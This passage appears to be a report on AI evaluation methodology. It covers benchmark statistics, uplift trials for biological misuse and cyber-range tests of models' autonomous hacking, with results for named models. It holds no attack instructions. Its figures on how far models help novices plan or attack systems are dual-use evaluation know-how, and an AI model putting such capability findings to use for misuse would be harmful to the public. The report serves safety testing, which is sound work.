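*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that a score of 80 per cent can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider class of similar questions from which the benchmark's questions might have been drawn. The best estimate is usually about the same for both, but the uncertainty is different.

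For generalised accuracy, the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond count as a sample. The standard error, a measure of how far the score would typically vary from one sample to the next, is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions. With one attempt per question and a score of 80 per cent, this gives

standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 198) ≈ 0.028

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.6 percentage points, each way, so it runs from roughly 74 to 86 per cent. If the evaluator had set aside most of the questions for tuning and reported on only 59, the interval would extend about 10 points each way. Narrowing it to 3 points each way would take about 680 questions.

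For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, and the only chance left is in the model's answers. Let *pᵢ* be the model's probability of answering question *i* correctly, *n* the number of questions and *m* the number of attempts at each. The standard error becomes

standard error = (1/*n*) × √( Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) / *m* )

A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, adds nothing to the sum. Suppose the model always answers 138 of the 198 questions correctly, always fails 20, and gets the other 40 right half the time. Its expected score is still about 80 per cent, but only those 40 questions contribute any uncertainty. The margins are then as follows, in percentage points either side of the score:

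| Attempts per question | These 198 questions | All questions of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.6 |

More attempts per question shrink the uncertainty about the model's score on these 198 questions toward zero. They reduce the uncertainty in the wider claim much less, because most of it comes from which questions happen to be in the benchmark, and only adding questions can reduce that part. With a single attempt per question, the evaluator can't calculate the first column, because one right answer isn't enough to tell whether the model would get the question right again.

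NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Suppose a second model scores 76 per cent, with a similar pattern of answers to the model in the example. After five attempts per question, the margin on the difference is about 2 points if the questions are fixed, so the 4-point lead is significant. If the questions are a sample and the evaluator treats the two results as independent, the margin is nearly 7 points and the lead is not significant. Comparing the models question by question would usually narrow the margin, because both face the same hard questions.

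Benchmark accuracy is the right measure for checking whether an update has made a model worse on a fixed set of tests. Most safety claims need generalised accuracy, because they concern a whole class of questions rather than 198 particular ones. Even the wider interval for generalised accuracy can understate the uncertainty, because it is calculated as if the questions were a random sample from that class, whereas benchmark authors usually choose questions they can write and grade.

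It also leaves out errors that push every answer in the same direction. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) found that models' sensitivity to changes in the input systematically inflates or deflates benchmark scores. One of its remedies is the clustered bootstrap, which recalculates the score many times from random selections of the data. If a benchmark contains several wordings of each question, the procedure selects them as a group, so that ten versions of one question aren't counted as ten independent pieces of evidence.

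### Modelling questions and models together

NIST's report also recommends an approach that is common in other fields but rare among AI evaluators, the generalised linear mixed model. A simple form of it is

ln( *pᵢⱼ* / (1 − *pᵢⱼ*) ) = *aⱼ* + *uᵢ*, where *uᵢ* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

Here *pᵢⱼ* is the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which can take any value. The term *aⱼ* is the model's ability and *uᵢ* is how easy the question is. Statisticians call *uᵢ* a random effect because they treat the questions as draws from a larger population.

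With an ability of 2 and a σ of 2, the model has an 88 per cent chance of answering a question of average difficulty correctly. Its chance falls to 50 per cent on a question one standard deviation harder, but rises only to 98 per cent on one that is one standard deviation easier. Because harder questions lower the model's accuracy more than easier ones raise it, its generalised accuracy, averaged over the whole population of questions, is about 78 per cent.

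Keller and colleagues fitted models of this family to results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST, the estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. The narrower intervals depend on further assumptions. The simple form above assumes that difficulty follows a bell curve and that a hard question is equally hard for every model. It also ignores guessing, which succeeds a quarter of the time on four-option questions. NIST says evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data.

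The fitted difficulties show that the chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. This matters to a ministry with an interest in chemistry, and the overall score would hide it. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models, so choosing "expert" questions may not make a test harder for AI.

The method can also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated attempts at the same question. On two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one about reading simple tables and one about spotting logical fallacies, a set of models averaged about 83 per cent. The models were more consistent across attempts at the same question on the table task than on the fallacy task, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next. In a safety test, variation between attempts lets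 an attacker succeed by asking again.

Some safety researchers already work this way. Encarnación and colleagues had twelve answers to every question in their comparison of an API with a chat product. Because answers to the same question are not independent, they gave each question its own random effect. They also adjusted their main tests for the number of comparisons they had made. The Stanford AIMS Lab explains in a textbook on AI measurement that any estimate of ability partly reflects the scaffold if the scaffold affects the results, so *aⱼ* describes a model together with its scaffold.

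Smaller teams can get part of the benefit from ready-made software. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a free package that reads a spreadsheet of scores, compares the models or prompts in it and marks those that are statistically tied. It can also correct a judge model's scores with prediction-powered inference, which the Network also mentions. For example, a judge might mark 12 per cent of 1,000 answers as harmful. If people check a random 100 of the 1,000 and mark 4 percentage points more of them as harmful than the judge did, the corrected estimate is 16 per cent. The confidence interval also accounts for the small human sample. The method performs poorly when people have labelled very few answers.

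### What the guidance leaves out

The Network's guide doesn't cover safeguard tests, propensity tests, uplift studies, tests of agents or assessments that need domain experts, and it doesn't explain how to build a new test. The guide defends this scope as a starting point, since automated tests are probably the first that a new third-party evaluator will run. But the omissions include most of the tests that bear directly on misuse and loss of control. UK AISI says the Network will concentrate on agents next, and in November 2026 NIST published a draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*.

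The Network also leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritise. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, offers a partial answer in a companion piece that UK AISI summarises. It recommends establishing which decision the test will inform and which results would change that decision, then starting with light tests and going deeper only if their results give a reason to.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects to the emphasis on accuracy and asks NIST to make reliability an objective in its own right. It divides reliability into four parts: consistency, whether an agent does the same thing when it gets the same task again; robustness, whether it copes with rephrased instructions or a failing tool; predictability, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail; and safety, how much damage its failures do. Two agents that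 both succeed on 70 per cent of tasks may differ on all four. Consistency, for example, matters because an operator can keep an agent away from the tasks it fails only if it fails the same ones each time.

The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally. Errors in a benchmark's answer key distort some measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the researchers removed known errors from a customer-service benchmark, predictability scores improved for almost all agents. They describe these findings as preliminary. The set of benchmarks was small, and the models are no longer the newest. But the argument for measuring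 reliability separately doesn't depend on the exact trend, and NIST's variance analysis also supports it.

The Princeton team runs every task five times and wants NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. Five runs are enough to reveal erratic behaviour, but not to establish that an agent will be dependable over a long period. An agent with a 95 per cent chance of success on a task has about a 77 per cent chance of succeeding five times in a row, but only a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 60 times in a row. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) used five attempts to estimate measures of success over 60. Calculating these measures directly from the observed success rates gave average errors of 13 to 15 percentage points on three datasets. A statistical model that first estimated how success rates were distributed across tasks reduced the errors to between 1 and 7 points. The direct calculation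 was more accurate on two of the datasets for estimates covering no more attempts than the evaluator had made, so the model is useful mainly for extrapolation.

NFHA and the other civil society groups ask NIST to widen the scope in another way, by making discrimination an explicit subject of testing in fields such as housing, lending and criminal justice. Evaluators would test for disparate treatment, where a model responds differently to otherwise identical people from different protected groups, and for disparate impact, where its outputs disadvantage one group overall. The letter also asks for human review, field tests and monitoring after release alongside automated benchmarks, and for advice on what to do when a test finds harm. These requests go well beyond a guide to benchmarking, and NIST could meet some of them better in separate documents. But discrimination does belong in AI 800-2's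 guidance on objectives, because an evaluator who never considers it when defining the construct won't choose a benchmark that can detect it.

### Custom assessments in place of a fixed test

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released in August as draft AI 200-2, describes a method for organisations to design their own assessments, whereas AI 800-2 helps evaluators run existing benchmarks well. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. In a "TEVV-Athlon", an organisation puts an AI system through a set of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks related to what the organisation wants to measure. The framework is meant for every kind of AI, from simple statistical models to agents. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October.

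Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, names the four stages: articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate. An organisation states its objectives before deciding what to measure and how. The publication advises companies to ask whether the assessment told them what they needed to know about the system in its intended use, rather than aim to show that the system has "passed TEVV".

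Under this framework, a hospital and a housing agency that buy the same chatbot would probably assess it differently, and they should, because the hospital needs to know whether the chatbot recognises an emergency and the agency needs to know whether it steers applicants by race. A tailored assessment is likely to be more informative than a general benchmark for a purchaser's own decision, but it is less useful to a government comparing ten models for the same dangerous capability. An organisation can combine the two approaches by including a fixed benchmark in its custom assessment, running it exactly as other testers do and reporting that score separately.

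## Testing for biological and chemical misuse

Evaluators have come closer to a reference protocol for biological misuse than for any other risk. Their tests range from multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark in minutes, to an experiment in which novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory. Chemistry has fewer public tests. *K-Bench* (2026), a paper on measuring AI agents in science, lists five benchmarks of laboratory procedure, three on biology and one on chemistry. The trials described below all concern biology, but their design would also suit chemistry.

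### From question sets to laboratory trials

The quickest tests consist of knowledge questions. One example, LAB-Bench, covers skills such as reading the literature, understanding laboratory protocols and interpreting figures. Its score measures a model's knowledge, not what a novice could do with the model's help. A good question set is expensive to build, though testing one more model on it costs little by comparison. METR (2026) puts the cost of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million and that of the Virology Capabilities Test at an estimated $0.4 million.

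Requiring long written answers removes the hints that multiple-choice options give. LifeSciBench, which *K-Bench* also lists, scores free answers to expert-level problems against rubrics. The main extra requirement is experts' time to write the rubrics and to grade the answers or check an automated grader. A rubric covers only the written answer, so a plan may score well and still fail in the laboratory.

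Troubleshooting tasks are closer to practical work, because the model must find what is wrong with an experiment or a protocol. BioLP-bench inserts errors into laboratory protocols and tests whether models can find them. BenchBench-Protocol takes its tasks from real corrections that scientists made to published protocols. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on Virology Capabilities Test questions in their own specialties. But experts wrote those questions in technical language and included the relevant facts. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which facts to mention.

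A human uplift study tests the person and the model together. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices computer-based problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

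Ten of the 57 participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with AI and without it, so their access to AI on each task was not randomly assigned. A few participants found published questions online, and a new model became available halfway through. These flaws make the exact ratio less certain, but they probably don't explain a fourfold difference.

Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) describes a longer planning exercise run by Anthropic. Participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or a version of Claude without its usual protections. Those who used Claude 4 models scored higher and made fewer errors that the expert graders considered important. Anthropic then switched on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. A real attempt would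 also take practical skill, materials and persistence, which a written plan doesn't test.

Only a laboratory trial tests whether people can do the physical work. Anthropic ran one on basic procedures in 2024 and found no evidence that Claude helped. The much larger 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR. Even that trial did not cover buying the materials or setting up a laboratory.

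At those prices, the laboratory trial was cheaper than building LAB-Bench. But LAB-Bench can be reused to test later models, whereas a trial covers only the models its participants used. METR adds that models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks within months, after which developers can no longer use the benchmark to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Developers therefore have to keep paying for new question sets as well as new trials.

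### Why a randomised trial is the candidate

In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides which laboratory students get AI, so any other differences between the groups also arise by chance, and researchers can calculate how large those differences are likely to be. Without random assignment, students who used AI might do better than those who did not because they were keener or had more free time.

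Statisticians describe this with two potential outcomes for each person: *Y*(1), the result with AI, and *Y*(0), the result without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person, but under random assignment the difference between the group averages estimates the average effect:

average effect = mean of *Y*(1) − mean of *Y*(0)

The estimate is easy to interpret only if everyone in the AI group gets the same treatment and nobody's assignment affects anyone else's result. AI makes both conditions hard to meet. A developer may update the model during the study, and participants in the control group may have a chatbot on their phones.

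Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies, six of them on biology. The studies had a median of 110 participants, and the researchers did not expect to publish three of them, for proprietary or security reasons. One interviewee complained that people confuse how well users perform with AI today with how well they would perform a few years after a release, when they have become better at using it. Most trials measure current performance, even though a release decision often depends on how well people will perform later.

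The RAND-led team matched the problems that interviewees described with nine kinds of remedy. Several would suit a standard directly:

- shared libraries of tasks, so that two studies measure the same thing;
- agreed rules for what the control group may use;
- training that brings participants to a similar level of skill with AI;
- fixed, numbered versions of the model;
- ways of keeping AI out of the control group.

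The other four are phased roll-outs that also serve as experiments, AI tools that speed up the research, further analysis after the trial, and rules for handling sensitive information. Only one interviewee came from an AI company, so the list may miss problems that developers face in their own trials.

The rule for control groups needs particular care. In both Zhang's study and the 2025 laboratory trial, the control group used the internet without AI, so the results measure what AI in general adds. A developer may want to know how much a new model adds to last year's models, which an attacker could already use. That effect could be much smaller, and measuring it would require a third group that uses the older models.

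*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 workshop paper, comes closest to a draft standard. It contains 33 guidelines, each with steps to follow, a rationale and the phase of research to which it applies. The guidelines rest on five principles. The first three are construct, internal and external validity, as defined earlier. Internal validity here requires that AI access, not another factor, caused the difference. The fourth, statistical conclusion validity, requires that the statistical evidence be strong enough to support the claim. The fifth is that outsiders can see what the researchers did, check it and repeat it.

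Under the guidelines, researchers who claim a new effect of AI should use a threshold of *p* < 0.005 instead of the customary 0.05, where *p* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if AI made no difference. They should report exact *p*-values, effect sizes and confidence intervals, and describe evidence as suggestive or strong instead of sorting it into significant and non-significant. Openness has four levels: disclosing what one did, sharing data and materials, having an independent party verify them, and having others repeat the analysis or the study.

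The strict threshold reduces the risk of wrongly concluding that AI helps. In a safety test, missing real help may be the more serious mistake, and a stricter threshold makes that mistake more likely unless the trial is larger. A safety standard would do better to focus on the upper end of the confidence interval, which shows how large an uplift is still consistent with the data.

The guidelines apply to trials on any subject, so they don't specify which biological tasks to use or who counts as a novice. The paper acknowledges that nobody has tested whether following them improves research, and it calls the framework a starting point for standard-setting. It notes that an earlier RAND paper, from 2025, covered evaluations in general and organised its advice around four stages: design, implementation, execution and documentation. STREAM, a reporting framework for chemical and biological tests,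 leaves out randomised trials.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the trial between June and August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

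Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions, working on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody produced anything dangerous. They taught participants laboratory safety and gave them goals but no instructions, so participants had to work out what to do and which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant items. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

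Both groups took a four-hour course on using AI before the assignment. The AI group could then use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. For the control group, the researchers blocked email, messaging and AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four of the 76 later reported using AI for the study, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

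Participants necessarily knew which group they were in, but the people who judged their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code numbers and mixed the groups together before anyone assessed them. The team registered its design before the trial and its statistical plan before it learned who was in which group. After registering the design but before learning the group assignments, it also lowered the success threshold for one task because participants had too little material to reach the original one. The team documented the changes, so others can inspect them. One funder, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

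The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed them. On the easiest core task, growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group. The difference just missed the usual threshold (*p* = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent (*p* = 0.025). That *p*-value is still well above the 0.005 threshold in the new guidelines, and regular attenders are no longer a purely random selection.

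After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the credible interval). This analysis carries less weight than the registered one because the team chose it after seeing those results.

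The AI group also got further through the work, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the figure as 16 of 17. AI users grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Yet they became less confident during the study that AI was helping them, and both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

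### How much uplift the trial could have missed

A non-significant result doesn't show that AI made no difference. For the three core tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from about −10 to about +7 percentage points. This excludes the 15-point rise that experts and experienced forecasters had predicted, from 12 per cent success without AI to 27 per cent with it. But the interval includes a rise from 5 to 10 per cent, which would double the number of novices who succeed.

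The team had planned for a much larger effect. Its pilot work suggested that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and about 75 people in each group are enough to detect such a gap. The true rates were far lower, so the trial lost most of its power, which is the probability of detecting an effect that exists. The team calculated that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

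To find the number of people a trial needs in each group, researchers can use the approximation

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with AI, *z*₁ depends on the significance threshold and *z*₂ on the power. For a two-sided threshold of 0.05 and 80 per cent power, they are 1.96 and 0.84. A rise from 5 to 10 per cent then gives

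*n* = 2.80² × (0.0475 + 0.0900) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

A trial would therefore need about 860 people in all, more than five times as many as in 2025. The same formula gives the other figures here, rounded to the nearest ten:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group, *p* < 0.05 | People per group, *p* < 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 | 730 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 | 330 |
| 20% | 40% | 80 | 130 |
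| 5% | 20% | 70 | 120 |

The first three rows all describe a doubling, which is hardest to detect when success is rare. Dropouts would push the numbers up further. Twenty-five of the 153 participants in 2025 left early or missed too many sessions.

At the 2025 trial's average of about $12,400 per participant, 860 people would cost nearly $11 million. The actual cost would be lower, since METR reports that most of the costs are fixed. METR considers finding skilled staff, especially people who can organise such a study, a greater obstacle than money.

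Researchers could learn more from a smaller trial by choosing an outcome that more people reach. Hong and colleagues did this by analysing how many steps each person completed. They estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that AI users tended to get further. This outcome has weaker construct validity, because someone can complete more steps and still fail to make anything. A standard could ask for both step counts and completion rates, and require researchers to name the main outcome beforehand.

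Better statistics would not show whether the result applies to other people or other models. The 2025 trial tested novices with a few hours of training in AI, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. A trained biologist might recognise a model's errors and ask better questions. METR wants pilot trials with expert teams to begin now, although experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

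### Unskilled hands or bad advice

Whether the result will last depends on why so few people succeeded. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire by doing a task and can't easily get from text. If this was the obstacle, better chatbots may not help novices much. But if people failed because the models gave bad advice, newer models could remove the obstacle within months.

A November 2026 reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, at least partly supports the second explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks. They looked at a step in the second core task that participants could complete entirely on a computer by choosing the right materials and method. The original analysis counted 56 members of the AI group as having chosen the right materials,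 but many of them had also requested wrong items, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones.

By the new count, only 29 of the original 56 people began the hands-on work with materials and a method that could have succeeded. Twelve of them succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was about 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for all 56. The 29 may have been more able or more careful than the rest, so the higher rate doesn't show what the others would have achieved with better advice. The new count does show that the first analysis blamed poor laboratory skill for some failures that began with a wrong choice on the computer.

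Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so they suggest that future trials with more advanced models could find more uplift. The previous October, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, had warned biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience as a defence, because the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. Both pieces give reasons to doubt that the 2025 result still holds, but neither measured how novices perform with a newer model.

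No public laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have done so either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relied on the 2025 trial for evidence on novices' laboratory work and on Zhang's study for evidence on computer work.

### Using cheap tests in place of a trial

The 2025 trial took a long time to prepare and ran for eight weeks, and its results appeared six months after it ended. According to METR, AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new leading models came out during the trial. The study added two of them partway through, so people in the AI group did not have the same tools throughout. Fixing the model versions, as the guidelines recommend, would have given a cleaner result, but the models tested would already have been out of date.

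Evaluators therefore have to judge most new models by cheaper tests, and they need to know how well those tests predict what a trial would find. There is little evidence on this. Zhang's study and the laboratory trial used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. AI multiplied accuracy by about four in Zhang's study and success on a typical task by perhaps 1.4 in the laboratory trial. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the participants, tasks and measures of success all differed. Still, they suggest that AI can help a lot with computer-based problems but only a little in the laboratory.

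Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial partly for high scores on benchmarks of protocols, virology and DNA assembly, but those models often gave novices wrong advice on a DNA assembly task. The scores may still have been accurate, because benchmark questions are well formed and a novice's questions may not be.

To calibrate a benchmark, researchers need trial results for several models, but the 2025 trial doesn't isolate the effect of even one, because participants could switch between models or use several at once. Even if each trial tested a single model, running two a year would produce only five results in two and a half years. With five points, the correlation between benchmark scores and measured uplift would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and the wide margin of error in each trial would make a high correlation harder to find.

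An inexpensive test can be useful without predicting the size of the uplift, as long as it identifies models that are too weak to help anyone. Benchmarks used to do this, since a model that knew less than an expert was unlikely to turn a novice into one. Leading models now outscore experts on most benchmarks, so the benchmarks have lost their specificity and flag every leading model, including any that would provide no uplift.

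The transcripts from the 2025 trial could provide a better inexpensive test. Evaluators could give each new model the novices' real questions, including their mistakes and missing details, and have experts judge the advice. The test would take days and would measure a failure known to have affected the novices' laboratory work. It would be imperfect because a better first answer would have led the novice to ask a different follow-up question. Evaluators would also need to keep the questions private so that models are not trained on them.

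METR proposes running trials about every six months alongside the quick tests for each release. Each trial would show whether the current benchmarks are still accurate, and developers would rely on those benchmarks until the next trial. Regular trials might also settle some disagreements about risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the 2025 results and one another's forecasts. The same forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

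The six-month schedule works only if a developer can act on a bad result. A company that runs its model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards after a trial, and some extra risk in the meantime may be tolerable. But if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), other people can keep using their copies even after a bad result, so the trial would have to come before publication.

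## Testing hacking and autonomous work

A model can carry out a computer attack by itself, unlike laboratory work such as growing cells, so evaluators can test for hacking without recruiting novices. A program can often check whether the attack succeeded. Both points also apply to much autonomous work, such as writing and debugging software for hours without supervision. In both kinds of test, the model works as an agent, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last.

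Even so, evaluators have no agreed reference protocol for either risk. An early mistake can ruin a long run, so results vary between runs, and long runs are expensive. The newest models also quickly become too capable for the tests to measure. METR enlarged its main set of tasks in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

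### From puzzles to simulated networks

UK AISI has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, at first by asking them questions in a chat. It then moved to capture-the-flag tasks, puzzles in which the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text, called the flag. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

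Each puzzle tests one skill, but a real attack takes dozens of steps across several computers. To test whether models can carry out such an attack, UK AISI built simulated networks called cyber ranges. The first, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and divides the attack into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. UK AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

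Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in development), which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

A second range, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of systems that run industrial equipment. The first Mythos checkpoint failed to finish it because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

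Both ranges are easier than most real targets. The model starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but can't say how it would fare against well-defended ones. UK AISI is now building ranges with active defences.

Other evaluators also use ranges, but their scores are not directly comparable. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50 per cent success rate on a set of range exercises. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model stopped making progress well before the end of The Last Ones, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. The results don't conflict, because the networks and scoring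 differ, but a reader who saw only "cyber range: 50 per cent" could misjudge the model's ability.

Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, has proposed a common way to score whole attacks. *Introducing SOLVE+* presents it as version 0.5. The company has also tried to make the targets more realistic. Its *FrontierCyber* argues that counting the flaws a model finds in software already in use isn't a benchmark, because the count depends on timing, tools, luck and the choice of system. A disclosed flaw also can't serve as a fresh test. Tests with planted or documented flaws are repeatable, but they cover only the routes of attack that their designers knew about. FrontierCyber therefore puts real systems inside a controlled environment.

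### What ten runs can support

Finishing 3 of 10 runs is a success rate of 30 per cent, but the true rate could be much lower or higher. For small numbers of runs, statisticians often calculate the 95 per cent confidence interval with the Wilson formula:

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, the formula gives 0.36 ± 0.25, or roughly 11 to 60 per cent. The results on The Last Ones then look like this:

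| Model | Runs finished | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

These runs can't establish that the newer checkpoint is better at this range. The newer checkpoint finished 6 runs and the older one finished 3, out of 20 in total. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 37 per cent of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower does also suggest that it is better.

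The runs also can't resolve the dispute over whether Mythos Preview was exceptional. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions sceptics who noted that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos checkpoint each finished three runs, but the intervals are so wide that one could be several times as likely to succeed as the other.

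Counting completed steps gives more information about each run than recording only whether the model finished. The difference between Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview's 22 may be real, even though the difference between 0 and 3 finishes could be chance. Checking this would require the step count for every run, but UK AISI's chart gives only the average, minimum and maximum. The steps also differ in difficulty, so a model that completes 22 of them hasn't necessarily done two-thirds of the work.

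A single success in ten runs shows that a model can carry out an attack under the test conditions. That may be the most important fact for a decision about misuse, because even with a success rate of 11 per cent, an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would have about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Ten failures are much weaker evidence that the model cannot carry out the attack, because a model with a success rate of up to 28 per cent could plausibly fail all ten runs.

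By the formula used for laboratory trials, about 40 runs per model are needed to distinguish a true rate of 30 per cent from one of 60 per cent. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. At those prices, 40 runs of 100 million tokens each would cost at least $40,000 before any discounts, compared with $1.9 million for the 2025 laboratory trial. But because all 40 runs would use the same simulated network, they would mainly reduce uncertainty about what NIST calls benchmark accuracy. Reducing uncertainty about generalised accuracy would require more networks.

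### How the budget changes the result

On the ranges, most models complete more steps the more tokens they may use, so the score depends on when the evaluator stops them. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, measured this effect on seven benchmarks. On five of these, they gave six models far more tokens than usual, let them submit answers repeatedly and ran each task five times under each set of conditions. The average gains from the larger budgets were very uneven:

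| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Raised to | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

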